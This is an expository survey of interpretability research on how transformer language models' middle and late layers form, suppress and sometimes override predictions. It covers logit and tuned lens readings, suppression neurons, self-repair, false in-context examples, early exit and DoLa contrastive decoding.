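| Claim about a token at a middle layer | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| An outside reader can decode it | A trained probe or a tuned lens recovers it on new prompts |
| The model's own output head can decode it | The logit lens ranks it high, and higher than on comparable prompts with other answers |
| It can cause an output | A swap or transplant changes what the model outputs in the predicted way |

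A Jacobian lens reading falls between the last two. It uses the model's output head and measured effects, but those effects are averages over other texts. Only an intervention on the prompt at hand can show whether the token matters there.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the same lens reading can control a model's behaviour on some tasks and have no effect on others. They gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages in languages such as Spanish and set it several tasks. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task. When the researchers swapped it for "French" at the same layers in each task, the model reported that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when the task was to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

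A token can also be top-ranked, and even have an effect, without being a candidate answer. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting, the top token at many layers was "orange", but the model went on to write the rest of "crookedly". In another example, Opus 4.5 had to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In the lens, 21 reached the top about 71 percent of the way through the network, 42 about eight percent later, and the correct answer, 49, only in the final layers. At the three-quarter mark, 21 was a step in the sum, and the model had not yet answered the question. Someone who compared that reading with the output would have mistaken it for a wrong answer that the late layers corrected.

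To show that the top-ranked token at layer 20 is already the model's answer, a researcher would need evidence that the model uses that token as its answer to the question. The token could instead be an intermediate value, an incidental association, or a word that the lens ranks highly on every prompt.

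## What the late layers do on ordinary text

A model's top prediction often changes between the middle layers and the output, even when the output is right. A late change on a hard question is therefore evidence of a fault only if it differs from what late layers do on ordinary text.

### From common words to specific ones

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) tracks the top next-token prediction through the layers of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. The models read English Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, and the tuned lens gave a prediction at every layer. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens in more than 75 percent of cases. These tokens make up about a quarter of the text and a third of the model's final predictions. By the output, the model had replaced about 80 percent of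 these common first-layer predictions and nearly all of the rare ones.

Gupta and colleagues describe this as guessing and then refining. The first layers have gathered little context, and without context the best guess is a common word. But the tuned lens could give the same readings even if the model had made no guess, because it predicts common tokens when a hidden state contains little information. The researchers also trained a lens that updated on the most common token a thousand times less often, and that token still dominated the early readings. They conclude that the readings reflect what the early states contain. That may well be right, but those states could contain almost no information about the next word, rather than a guess that it is "the".

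How early a prediction appears depends on the kind of token. The table gives the average layer at which the model's eventual output token first reached the top of the lens's ranking. Both models have 32 layers.

| Token in the output | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | about 5 | about 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | about 20 | about 20 |
| Fact that fits in one token | 15 | 20 |
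| First token of a longer fact | 25 | 25 |

The figure for determiners probably overstates how early the model settles on them. If the lens outputs "the" by default at layer 5, every sentence that continues with "the" will count as settled by that layer.

The figures for facts cover only questions that the models answered correctly. In three-token answers, such as "New York City" for the location of the Statue of Liberty, the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. "City" is easy to predict after "New York". Layer 27 is in the last quarter of the network, so a correct answer can first appear in the late layers during normal operation.

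Gupta and colleagues tested models on tasks with fixed options, such as exam questions with options A to D and reviews to classify as positive or negative. The valid options rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the network, and the models then chose among them. To check this without the lens, the researchers copied the hidden state from a review into an exam question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they copied the state in early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it after the transition. By then, the state determined which set of words the answer would come from. The experiment did not test whether the state also determined which of the two words the model would choose.

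The middle-layer readings were also biased somewhat towards A on exam questions, and on reviews "positive" led on average until the last layer. A bias like this can produce apparent overrides. Suppose the middle-layer reading is "positive" for every review, half of the reviews are positive, and the model classifies 90 percent of each kind correctly. Per 100 reviews there will be 45 late corrections and 5 overrides. In those 5 cases the reading was right and the output wrong, but the late layers did not undo a correct judgement, because the reading never depended on the review.

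### Four proposed stages

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They propose that all of them work in four stages:

1. **Detokenization.** Early attention heads look mostly at nearby tokens and join the pieces of a word or name.
2. **Feature engineering.** The model works out properties such as which sense of a word the context calls for. Probes for whether "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences do best around the middle layers, but logit lens entropy is still high there.
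3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about the midpoint, many neurons each raise the logits of particular tokens, and entropy falls steadily.
4. **Residual sharpening.** In the last few layers, neurons that lower particular tokens become more common than neurons that raise them. The vectors that the MLPs add also grow sharply, and entropy generally keeps falling.

The entropy curve relies on the logit lens, so a change in the make-up of the hidden state can look like a change in confidence. Lad and colleagues ran a second experiment that avoids this problem by measuring the model's real output after a block of five consecutive layers is run twice. When the block came from the second half of the network, the output had lower entropy than the unmodified model's. Repeating layers at 80 to 90 percent of depth also improved benchmark scores. If these layers mainly damaged answers the model had already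 reached, running them twice should have lowered the scores.

The boundaries between stages are approximate, and two stages can overlap in one layer. The stages describe averages over a million tokens of text, so a single prediction may develop differently.

### Deleting and swapping layers

In four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, Lad and colleagues deleted each layer in turn and, in separate tests, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top predictions. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so some of what those layers compute doesn't depend on their order.

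The layers at either end of the network were much more sensitive. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage to some models, though the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. On three benchmarks, interventions on the first and last layers generally reduced performance the most. But in Belrose and colleagues' deletion experiment, only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other barely affected how well the model predicted text. How much the last layer matters seems to vary between models.

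In several models, the last layer was one of the most harmful to disturb. If late layers only distorted finished answers, it should be one of the safest to remove, so this result counts against the output subsystem account on the Removal test. But swapping the last two layers spread the output over many tokens instead of settling it on a wrong one. This weakens the evidence, because the models may still have computed an answer that they could no longer output.

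The model's robustness to deleting any one of the other layers doesn't support the output subsystem account either, because it is greatest in the middle of the network and each deletion leaves all the other late layers in place. The percentages also measure agreement with the original model, not correctness. At 72 to 95 percent agreement, 5 to 28 percent of next-token predictions changed, and some of those changes may have been improvements.

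### Neurons that raise or lower particular tokens

If a neuron has activation $a$ and output direction $w_{\text{out}}$, its direct effect on the logits, leaving aside the final normalization, is

$$\Delta z = a\,W_U w_{\text{out}}$$

The vector $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ has one entry per vocabulary token. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) classifies neurons by how these entries are distributed. Some neurons have mostly small entries and a few extreme ones, which gives the distribution high kurtosis (heavy tails). If the extreme entries are mainly positive, the neuron is called a prediction neuron and raises the logits of those tokens when active, while a suppression neuron has mainly negative extreme entries and lowers them. The pattern was similar in five GPT-2 Medium models and in five Pythia models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

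This classification assumes that activations are positive. That is roughly true of GPT-2, but Llama and Qwen models use gated neurons, whose activation is a product:

$$a = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the normalized hidden state, and Swish is close to zero for negative inputs and grows with positive ones. When the second factor is negative, the neuron subtracts $w_{\text{out}}$ instead of adding it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. But under the classification above, this reversal would turn a prediction neuron into a suppression neuron, so the rise in suppression neurons in the last layers of the Llama and Qwen models is hard to interpret.

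Gerstner and Schütze avoid this difficulty by measuring the cosine similarity between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$. A neuron adds more of the direction it detects if the similarity is strongly positive, and removes that direction if it is strongly negative. For example, a neuron with strongly negative similarity that detected "review" as a likely next word would typically make "review" less likely. In all 12 models they examined, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, the median similarity was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. So newer models also tend to subtract late in the network, although we can't tell from the weights alone how often these neurons are active or how much they change the output.

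### Heads and MLPs that lower the leading token

Some attention heads also lower tokens. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines one in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 Small, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero). It works in three steps:

1. Earlier layers raise the logit of a token that already appears in the text, for example "John".
2. At the position where the model makes its prediction, the head detects that "John" is a leading candidate and attends to the earlier "John".
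3. The head adds a vector that lowers the logit of "John".

If nothing has raised "John", the head has little effect. This also explains how it interacts with L11H10, a head of the same kind in the last layer. The first head normally lowers "John" before L11H10 acts. When researchers ablate the first head, "John" stays high and L11H10 lowers it more. This is an example of self-repair, in which other components partly compensate for an ablation. The same kind of head exists in GPT-2 Medium and, in a weaker form, in Pythia models.

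Late MLPs can do something similar on a larger scale. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that in Chinchilla 7B, late MLPs often lowered the logit of the most probable token, and lowered it less after the researchers knocked out an attention layer that had been promoting that token. Other attention layers also compensated by promoting the token more. At middle layers, where these two effects were strongest, they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At that rate, knocking out an attention layer that contributes 2 points to a token's logit would lower the final logit by only about 0.6.

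Self-repair is puzzling because nobody removes layers from a model in normal use. Chinchilla 7B repairs itself even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. This counts against the hypothesis that models learn self-repair from dropout. Negative feedback is a simpler explanation for the MLPs' part in self-repair. If a component lowers a token's score in proportion to the token's lead, it lowers the score less when that lead shrinks.

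*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces this effect to single neurons in the last MLP of Pythia-160M. The researchers replaced the output of one attention head with its output on other text, then found the neuron that compensated most for each token. In many cases, that neuron had been lowering the token's score and lowered it less after the replacement. Yet the MLP as a whole almost always raised the score. So finding late neurons that lower the right answer's score doesn't show that their layer lowers it too.

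Self-repair also complicates the Removal test, because removing a component that is very important in the intact model may do little damage. The same problem applies to experiments that ablate late heads on misleading prompts.

On the Content test, these components look more like a separable stage. The rules "lower a predicted token that already appears in the text" and "lower whichever token leads" both apply to any subject matter, though that doesn't necessarily make them harmful. *The Hydra Effect* suggests that the MLPs involved may have no clear meaning in terms of the input, because they respond to the model's own intermediate predictions.

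### Why lowering a leading token can be right

After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", but a model that only copies names from the text may rank "John" higher because it appears twice. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) shows that Pythia models do this for a time early in training. At its worst, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the right name higher on only 32 percent of prompts, compared with 50 percent for guessing, even though its predictions of ordinary text were still improving. It already had heads that copied the repeated name, but the head that later makes that name less likely gave less than 1 percent of its attention to the name's second mention. A thousand training steps later, that share had risen to 85 percent.

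When Dahiya and Blondin copied this one head's fully trained parameters into the early model, accuracy rose from 32 to 69 percent. In the fully trained model, replacing the head's output with an average reduced the right name's lead from 3.79 to 1.13 logits and lowered accuracy to 78 percent. They found comparable heads in the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models.

Between the copying heads and the suppressing head, the model's intermediate prediction might favor "John", with "Mary" overtaking it only after suppression. That correction would be late, but not always very late. The suppressing heads are just before the last quarter of the network in the 160-million and 1-billion-parameter models, and near the middle in the 410-million-parameter model.

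Lowering a token can even be right when that token is the correct answer. Suppose that in a certain kind of context the earlier layers give one token a probability of 0.9, but it is the next token only 70 percent of the time. Suppose also that a single rival accounts for the rest. If the model gives the first token probability $p$, its average training loss is

$$L(p) = -0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

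Suppose a model gives its top token probability $p$, and that token is correct 70 percent of the time. If all other tokens are treated as one alternative, the average loss is $-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$, which is 0.76 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.61 at $p = 0.7$. A component that lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.7 therefore improves the model's predictions on average, even though it takes probability away from the right token in 70 percent of cases. The top token still ranks first. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* notes that suppression neurons seem to be active when a token from their set is plausible but not certain, which is when this reduction would help. The entropy neurons of Stolfo and colleagues can also lower confidence, but they don't target particular tokens.

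A late component that pushes against the right answer is therefore part of normal operation, and the Direction test is needed to tell whether the component does more harm than good.

### Looped models and a closing block

The architecture of an ordinary transformer doesn't mark where an output stage would begin, but some looped models have such a boundary. A looped model runs one block of layers several times before it produces a token, and many designs add opening and closing layers that run only once. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared several looped models in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. Ouro 1.4B loops all 24 of its layers, so it has no closing block. A version of Llama 3.2 1B that other researchers converted into a looped model has four opening layers, six looped layers and four closing layers.

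Ouro's prediction and suppression neurons are in the loop, while those in the other designs tend to be in the closing block, probably because preparing a prediction too early creates extra work. In Ouro's later passes, logit lens accuracy falls in the first layers and then recovers, as if those layers had to convert the previous pass's prediction back into a form suitable for further computation. A closing block lets the model convert to tokens once, at the end.

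This is some evidence that turning a hidden state into token predictions can be separate from the rest of the computation. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because the designers chose the boundary and Ouro works without one. The converted Llama model also started with the weights of an ordinary model, so training may have left its output neurons where they already were, near the end. Huginn-0125 and Parcae are better evidence that training itself puts these neurons in a closing block, because they are looped models trained from scratch.

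Even there, the location of the neurons doesn't show that the loop has computed the answer before the closing block begins. Blayney and colleagues treat the neuron counts as secondary because they come from fixed weights, and so are the same on every pass and every prompt. Their results on school science questions are more direct evidence of whether late layers do harm. Logit lens accuracy generally rose towards the end of the network, but it would have fallen if the closing stage mostly spoiled finished answers.

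## Correct answers that later layers override

Researchers found overrides in image classifiers before they looked for them in language models. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) attached small classifiers to six layers of existing networks and trained each one to predict an image's category from its layer's output. One of the networks, VGG-16, classified 59 percent of images correctly on a 200-category test. On another 16 percent, the final answer was wrong but at least one of the six added classifiers was right. The researchers called this the destructive effect of overthinking, and it accounted for up to half of a network's errors.

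This way of counting is generous, because an image counts as lost if any of the six classifiers was right, even though nobody could know in advance which one to trust. One study of language models gives better evidence of an override. It shows that one particular layer gives better answers than the output across all inputs, and that removing a later component restores those answers.

### False examples in the prompt

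Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models up to 40 labelled texts followed by a new text to label. The labels were all correct in one version of the prompt and all consistently wrong in another, where every positive review had the label "negative" and every negative one "positive". The researchers tested 11 models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters on 14 tasks, including sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and topic classification.

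The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J was 28 points less accurate after 40 examples with false labels than after 40 with correct labels. On tasks with more than two classes, it chose the wrong label that continued the false pattern about twice as often as it did with no examples, so the false labels did more than cause random errors.

Halawi and colleagues read the middle layers with the logit lens. They counted a reading as correct if the right label's probability was above that label's median across the data set. Under this rule, a lens that favoured "positive" equally on every review would do no better than guessing, so a constant bias can't explain the results.

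In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were true or false. In later layers, it rose with true examples and fell with false ones. This split began around the middle of the network or earlier: between layers 13 and 14 of 28 in GPT-J on all but two of the data sets, at layer 9 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B, and between layers 13 and 17 of 32 in Llama2-7B. With false examples, answers read from GPT-J after layer 16 were better than its final output on all but one data set.

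To find out which components cause the drop, the researchers zeroed the output of components after layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT2-XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX-20B. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Examples | Full model | Without later heads | Without later MLPs | Without later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | False | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
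| GPT-J | Correct | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT2-XL | False | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT2-XL | Correct | 54.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | False | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Correct | 61.7 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 62.2 |

In GPT-J, removing the later attention heads restored about 10 points of accuracy, as much as removing the later layers entirely, while removing the later MLPs had almost no effect. The effect was smaller in GPT2-XL. In GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest of the three, no removal changed accuracy with false examples by more than the error. With correct examples, removing the later MLPs lowered accuracy by about 5 points.

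Halawi and colleagues then looked for individual heads that copy false labels. One of their toy prompts labels vegetables such as "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport". When the model has to label "beet", some heads attend to the earlier labels and raise the logit of "sport". The researchers scored every head in GPT-J for this behaviour on the toy data and selected the top five, about 1 percent of all heads. These five raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while the average difference for random sets of five was −0.04. On the 14 real tasks, removing the top five closed an average of 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap between true and false prompts and hardly affected accuracy with correct examples. Removing five random heads did very little.

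This is good causal evidence that a few heads turn a correct reading into a wrong output. It favours the output subsystem account on the Removal test, because GPT-J does almost as well on these tasks without its later heads when the examples are correct. But it favours the unfinished computation account on the Information test, because the heads bring in the labels from the prompt, which have had little effect on the layer 13 reading.

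It is also debatable whether the output is a mistake. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting how a text continues, and after 40 swapped labels the next label will probably be swapped too. One check suggests that the middle layers had not yet applied the examples. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on a set of film reviews, the middle layers no longer beat guessing on false prompts. Only the examples give "A" and "B" a meaning, so the correct answers read from the middle layers seem to depend on what the label words ordinarily mean, before the model accounts for how the prompt uses them.

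### Letter counting

Datta and colleagues tested 12 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, on 10,000 letter-counting prompts that contained nothing false to copy. The right count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33 percent, and most models scored close to that. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while Llama models gave each count about equally often, whatever the word. Instruction tuning changed these answer patterns somewhat but raised accuracy only to around 40 percent.

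The researchers trained a linear probe for each letter and tested it on words it had not seen in training. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes recovered the count within single tokens more than 90 percent of the time in the early layers. Accuracy was lower for whole words, and lower still at the position where the model gives its answer. Some of the information therefore never reaches that position in a form that a linear probe can read, and the last layers cannot have caused that part of the failure. In patching experiments, the researchers found no attention head that specialises in carrying the count to the answer position. Instead, heads in many layers each contributed a little.

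The probes could recover the count whether the model's answer was right or wrong. Datta and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has the answer but fails to use it. But it also suggests that the encoded count has little influence on the output. For example, a model that always answers 1 is right whenever the count is 1, even if it never uses the encoded count. If the encoded count doesn't affect the answer in either case, it is hard to say that the last layers overrode a correct answer.

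Evidence that the last layers push the model toward wrong answers comes from the logit lens, which researchers used to measure how much each component widened the probability gap between the model's wrong answer and the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the widening came from both the attention heads and the MLPs in the last two layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP accounted for nearly all of it, about 7.5 percentage points, while the last layer's attention heads added only 0.2 points.

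Patching experiments give some support. One late head in Qwen2.5-3B consistently pushed against the right digit, undoing 10 to 15 percent of the difference between the original prompt and an altered one. But these experiments used only prompts on which the model already favoured the right digit, so the head pushes against the right answer even when the model gets it right. Suppressing heads also push against leading tokens on ordinary text, so this may not be a fault specific to counting.

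### Long options and forbidden words

Vision-language models tend to choose long answer options over short ones. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified birds correctly 64.9 percent of the time when all four options were long. Its accuracy fell to 26.6 percent when the correct option was the only short one, and rose to 93.4 percent when it was the only long one. GPT-4o had the same bias, scoring 45.2 percent when only the correct option was short and 92.8 percent when only the correct option was long.

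In logit-lens readouts, the longest wrong option overtook the short correct one at layer 14 of 28 on average, and the model's choice usually stopped changing by layer 24. When the researchers blurred the pictures, the long options took the lead earlier, at a median of layer 11 instead of 19 among the errors. So the timing depends on how clear the pictures are, which a fixed adjustment at the output would not explain.

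The study describes this as late layers suppressing visual evidence that the early layers already contain. Yet the early readings gave each option a probability of about 0.25, as a reading with no information would. The claim can be checked against a correction the researchers tried, which replaced the model's answer with an early choice, taken from the average of layers 5 to 12, whenever the two disagreed in a way that suggested length bias. Accuracy rose from 26.6 to 45.5 percent when the correct option was short, but fell from 93.4 to 24.7 percent when it was long.

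These figures are almost exactly what random early choices would produce. Suppose the early choice is a blind guess among four options, and it replaces the model's answer whenever it is shorter. When the correct option is the only short one, the guess repairs a quarter of the errors:

$$26.6 + 0.25 \times 73.4 = 45.0$$

When the correct option is the only long one, a right answer survives only if the guess also lands on it:

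$$0.25 \times 93.4 = 23.4$$

The researchers also tried a version of the rule that is given the length of the correct option, short or long. It did better on both kinds of question, which they take as confirmation that early layers are less biased. But if only one option is short and the rule is given that the correct answer is short, switching to a much shorter option can only help. Across two models and four sets of questions with short correct options, the rule repaired between 13 and 37 percent of errors, with an average of 24 percent. Guessing, which also has no length bias, would repair 25 percent. The early layers may well be free of length bias, but at least when read with the logit lens, they contained no correct answer for later layers to override.

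Forbidden words also appear late. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to answer questions in one word without using the obvious one, for example to name the capital of France without using "Paris". It broke the rule in 5 percent of samples when the word was unlikely without the instruction, and in 44 percent when it was very likely. Among the very likely words, the instruction lowered the average probability from 0.94 to 0.86 for those the model went on to use, and from 0.93 to 0.22 for the rest.

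Whether or not the model obeyed the instruction, the last layer's MLP raised the forbidden word's logit and its attention lowered it. When the model failed, the MLP raised the logit more (by 12.4 against 9.7) and attention lowered it less (by 0.8 against 1.2). To test causation, the researchers took the hidden state at the answer position from a run without the instruction and copied it into a run with it. Doing this at layers up to 17 changed almost nothing. At the last layer, it raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38 in cases where the model had obeyed. So the state at this position holds little of the instruction's effect before layer 18, and there is no earlier decision to obey for the last layers to reverse.

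### What a study of errors leaves out

The forbidden-word study also shows why failures should be compared with successes. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90 percent of failures, but also in 93 percent of successes, so this pattern doesn't explain the failures. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, didn't make this comparison. The revised version includes it and no longer offers attention as an explanation.

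Datta and colleagues' layer-by-layer figures have a similar problem, because they come only from prompts that the model got wrong. On those prompts the chosen digit must end up above the right one, so some part of the network has to appear to push it there. This would happen even if the last layer had no tendency to suppress right answers. Suppose the three digits are tied before the last layer, which then adds a random amount to each logit, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of three such amounts averages 0.85. The right digit gets the largest amount a third of the time, and its overall average has to be zero, so on the remaining prompts it averages −0.42:

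$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.85) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-0.42) \approx 0$$

On the wrong outputs alone, the last layer therefore appears to favour the chosen digit over the right one by 0.85 + 0.42 = 1.27 logits. On the right outputs, it would appear to promote the right digit just as strongly. This pattern may describe the Llama models fairly well, since their answers are spread almost evenly over the three counts. The Qwen models instead push towards 1 on every prompt. This hurts when the count is 2 or 3 but helps when it is 1, and a sample of wrong outputs leaves out the cases where it helped.

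The same thing happens when researchers count overrides. Imagine 100 questions on which a middle layer gives the right answer 60 times and the output 70 times:

| | Output right | Output wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle reading right | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Middle reading wrong | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The late layers corrected 20 of the middle layer's answers and spoiled 10, a net gain of 10. Someone who examines only the model's 30 errors will find the 10 spoiled answers, a third of the errors, but miss the corrections. That fraction may also be no better than chance. If there are three possible answers, a middle-layer reading that contains no information will be right on about a third of them.

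The false-example experiments avoid this problem because Halawi and colleagues scored every prompt. In letter counting, the later layers could still be doing net harm. The models' outputs are so close to chance that any lens reading from a middle layer with useful information would be more accurate, and overrides would then outnumber late corrections. Testing this would require the accuracy of the lens's top digit on all 10,000 prompts, including those the model got right.

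*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found few overrides even though it looked only at errors, so selection can't explain its result. It examined factual questions that models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answered wrongly with a probability of at least 0.95. In a layer-by-layer analysis of Mistral-7B, the correct answer's token ranked first in only about 4 percent of these cases, and below 50th in more than 35 percent. Linear probes didn't find the correct answer in the hidden states either. The wrong answers pulled ahead only in the last 15 percent of layers, but so did correct answers that the model gave with the same confidence. For factual errors of this kind, a late change in the layer-by-layer reading usually doesn't mean that the model has overridden a correct answer.

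### Whether earlier layers can recover lost answers

If late layers override correct answers, using an earlier layer should recover some of them. In the example of 100 questions, always using the middle reading would lower the score from 70 to 60. A perfect rule for choosing between the middle reading and the output would raise it to 80, but it is difficult to find a rule that comes close.

Kaya and colleagues tried early exit, which stops at the first internal classifier whose confidence is above a threshold. It raised VGG-16's accuracy only from 58.6 to 60.4 percent, while an ideal choice among the internal classifiers and the final output would have reached 75 percent. The correct answers that later layers overrode had an average confidence of about 0.3 when they appeared, compared with about 0.6 for other correct answers, so early exit usually did not stop at them.

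Early exit worked much better against a deliberate attack. The network had been trained to classify any image with a small white square in the corner as a dog, and early exit raised its accuracy on such images from 12 to 84 percent. Here the same late fault affected every image with the square, and most of the earlier readings were confident and correct.

False examples in a prompt resemble that attack in some ways. Removing GPT-J's later layers gains 10.3 points on prompts with false examples and loses 1.5 on prompts with correct ones. By these figures, always removing them would raise the average score only if more than about 13 percent of prompts contained only false examples. Removing just the five copying heads loses fewer points on prompts with correct examples, but it requires knowing which heads to remove.

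Researchers mostly study early exit in language models to save time, not to improve answers. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation an ideal exit rule could save. They ran each model in full, then let it stop at any layer whose logits were similar enough to the final ones, as long as accuracy fell by no more than about 5 points. On a broad set of exam questions, Llama2-7B could skip 4.7 percent of its layers, Llama3-8B 0.2 percent and Qwen2-7B none. The best result was 7.3 percent, for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. These results give little evidence about overrides, because a rule based on similarity to the final output is poorly suited to finding correct answers that the output no longer contains. They are some evidence against the idea that late layers only put a finished answer into words,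 although the method may miss answers that could be read with a better lens.

DoLa (short for decoding by contrasting layers), which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses an early layer differently. At each token it compares the last layer's distribution $q_L$ with that of an earlier layer $q_P$, and gives every candidate token $x$ the score

$$\text{score}(x) = \ln\frac{q_L(x)}{q_P(x)}$$

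DoLa compares the last layer with the earlier layer whose distribution differs most from the last layer's. As *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, users choose the range of layers to search using validation data, and only tokens that are plausible under the last layer's distribution can be candidates. If the probability of a common wrong answer rises from 0.4 to 0.5 between the two layers and that of the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the ratios are 1.25 and 3, so DoLa chooses the right answer even though the model alone wouldn't have.

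DoLa rewards tokens that gained probability late, so it can't bring back an answer that the late layers pushed down. Suppose an early layer gives the correct digit, 3, a probability of 0.5 and the wrong digit, 1, a probability of 0.3, and the last layer reverses them. The ratio of last-layer to early-layer probability is 0.6 for the 3 and 1.67 for the 1, so DoLa favours the wrong digit even more strongly than the model did. DoLa helps when late layers move towards the correct answer but not far enough, so its success would be evidence that late layers add correct information rather than override it. SLED, a related method from 2024, compares the last layer with many earlier ones and uses the differences to adjust the final logits. It makes a similar assumption about the direction of change.

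DoLa's gains have mostly not carried over to newer models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested it on ten models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, using the best settings they found for each. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 26 to 32 percent in the first Llama 7B and from 23 to 26 percent in Pythia-6.9B. Accuracy stayed the same in five models and fell in three, including a drop from 44 to 39 percent in Qwen2-72B. Part of the original gain came from a scoring error. The first DoLa experiments added up the scores as if they were log-probabilities, which can favour answers of a certain length. Correcting this lowered one measure for Llama 7B from 0.64 to 0.52, still above the 0.41 without DoLa.

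Da Silva and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because an early layer doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. In most models, the probabilities of both are very low in the early layers and start to rise at the same layer. *PruneCD* (2025) reports that DoLa often chooses the earliest layer available. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chosen layers had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the output. The highest possible entropy for that model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is 11.76. If $q_P$ is nearly the same for every token, dividing by it leaves the last layer's ranking almost unchanged. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that DoLa gave inconsistent results in models that answer questions about sound and was sometimes worse than ordinary decoding.

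Huang and colleagues also tried DoLa on confident errors. On 4,422 factual questions, it reduced these errors in Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 324 to 297 and kept 97.1 percent of the answers that had been right. If about half of the model's answers were right, roughly its accuracy on the full question set, DoLa would have lost about 64 right answers, more than two for every confident error it removed. Some of the removed errors may still have been wrong answers, only less confident ones.

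## Wrong answers that later layers correct

In the example of 100 questions, the later layers made 10 right answers wrong but corrected 20 wrong ones. Deng studied corrections of this kind, in which a model's middle layers lean towards the wrong answer but its output is right.

### Measuring a wrong lean

The study uses 278 pairs of short contexts. The contexts in a pair differ by a flipped value in 200 pairs, an added explicit negation in 48 and a changed permission in 30. Each pair has two candidate answers, which are the same for both contexts. An invented example is "The mushroom is edible. Eating it is" (context *a*) and "The mushroom is not edible. Eating it is" (context *b*), with the candidates "safe" and "dangerous".

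At each layer, the logit lens gives the lead of "safe" over "dangerous" in each context. Deng subtracts one lead from the other and calls the result the difference-in-differences:

$$m_x(\ell) = z_{\ell,x}(\text{safe}) - z_{\ell,x}(\text{dangerous}), \qquad \text{DiD}(\ell) = m_a(\ell) - m_b(\ell)$$

This number should be positive, because "safe" should have a larger lead when the mushroom is edible. Suppose that at a middle layer "safe" leads by 0.4 in context *a* and by 1.0 in context *b*. The difference is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, so the word "not" has made "safe" more likely instead of less. If at the output "safe" leads by 3 in *a* and trails by 2 in *b*, the difference is 3 − (−2) = +5.

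The subtraction removes any constant bias in the lens. A lens that is biased towards "safe" by 2 logits in both contexts gives a difference of zero, so such a bias can't produce a wrong lean. Whenever the difference is negative, the reading must be wrong for at least one of the two contexts.

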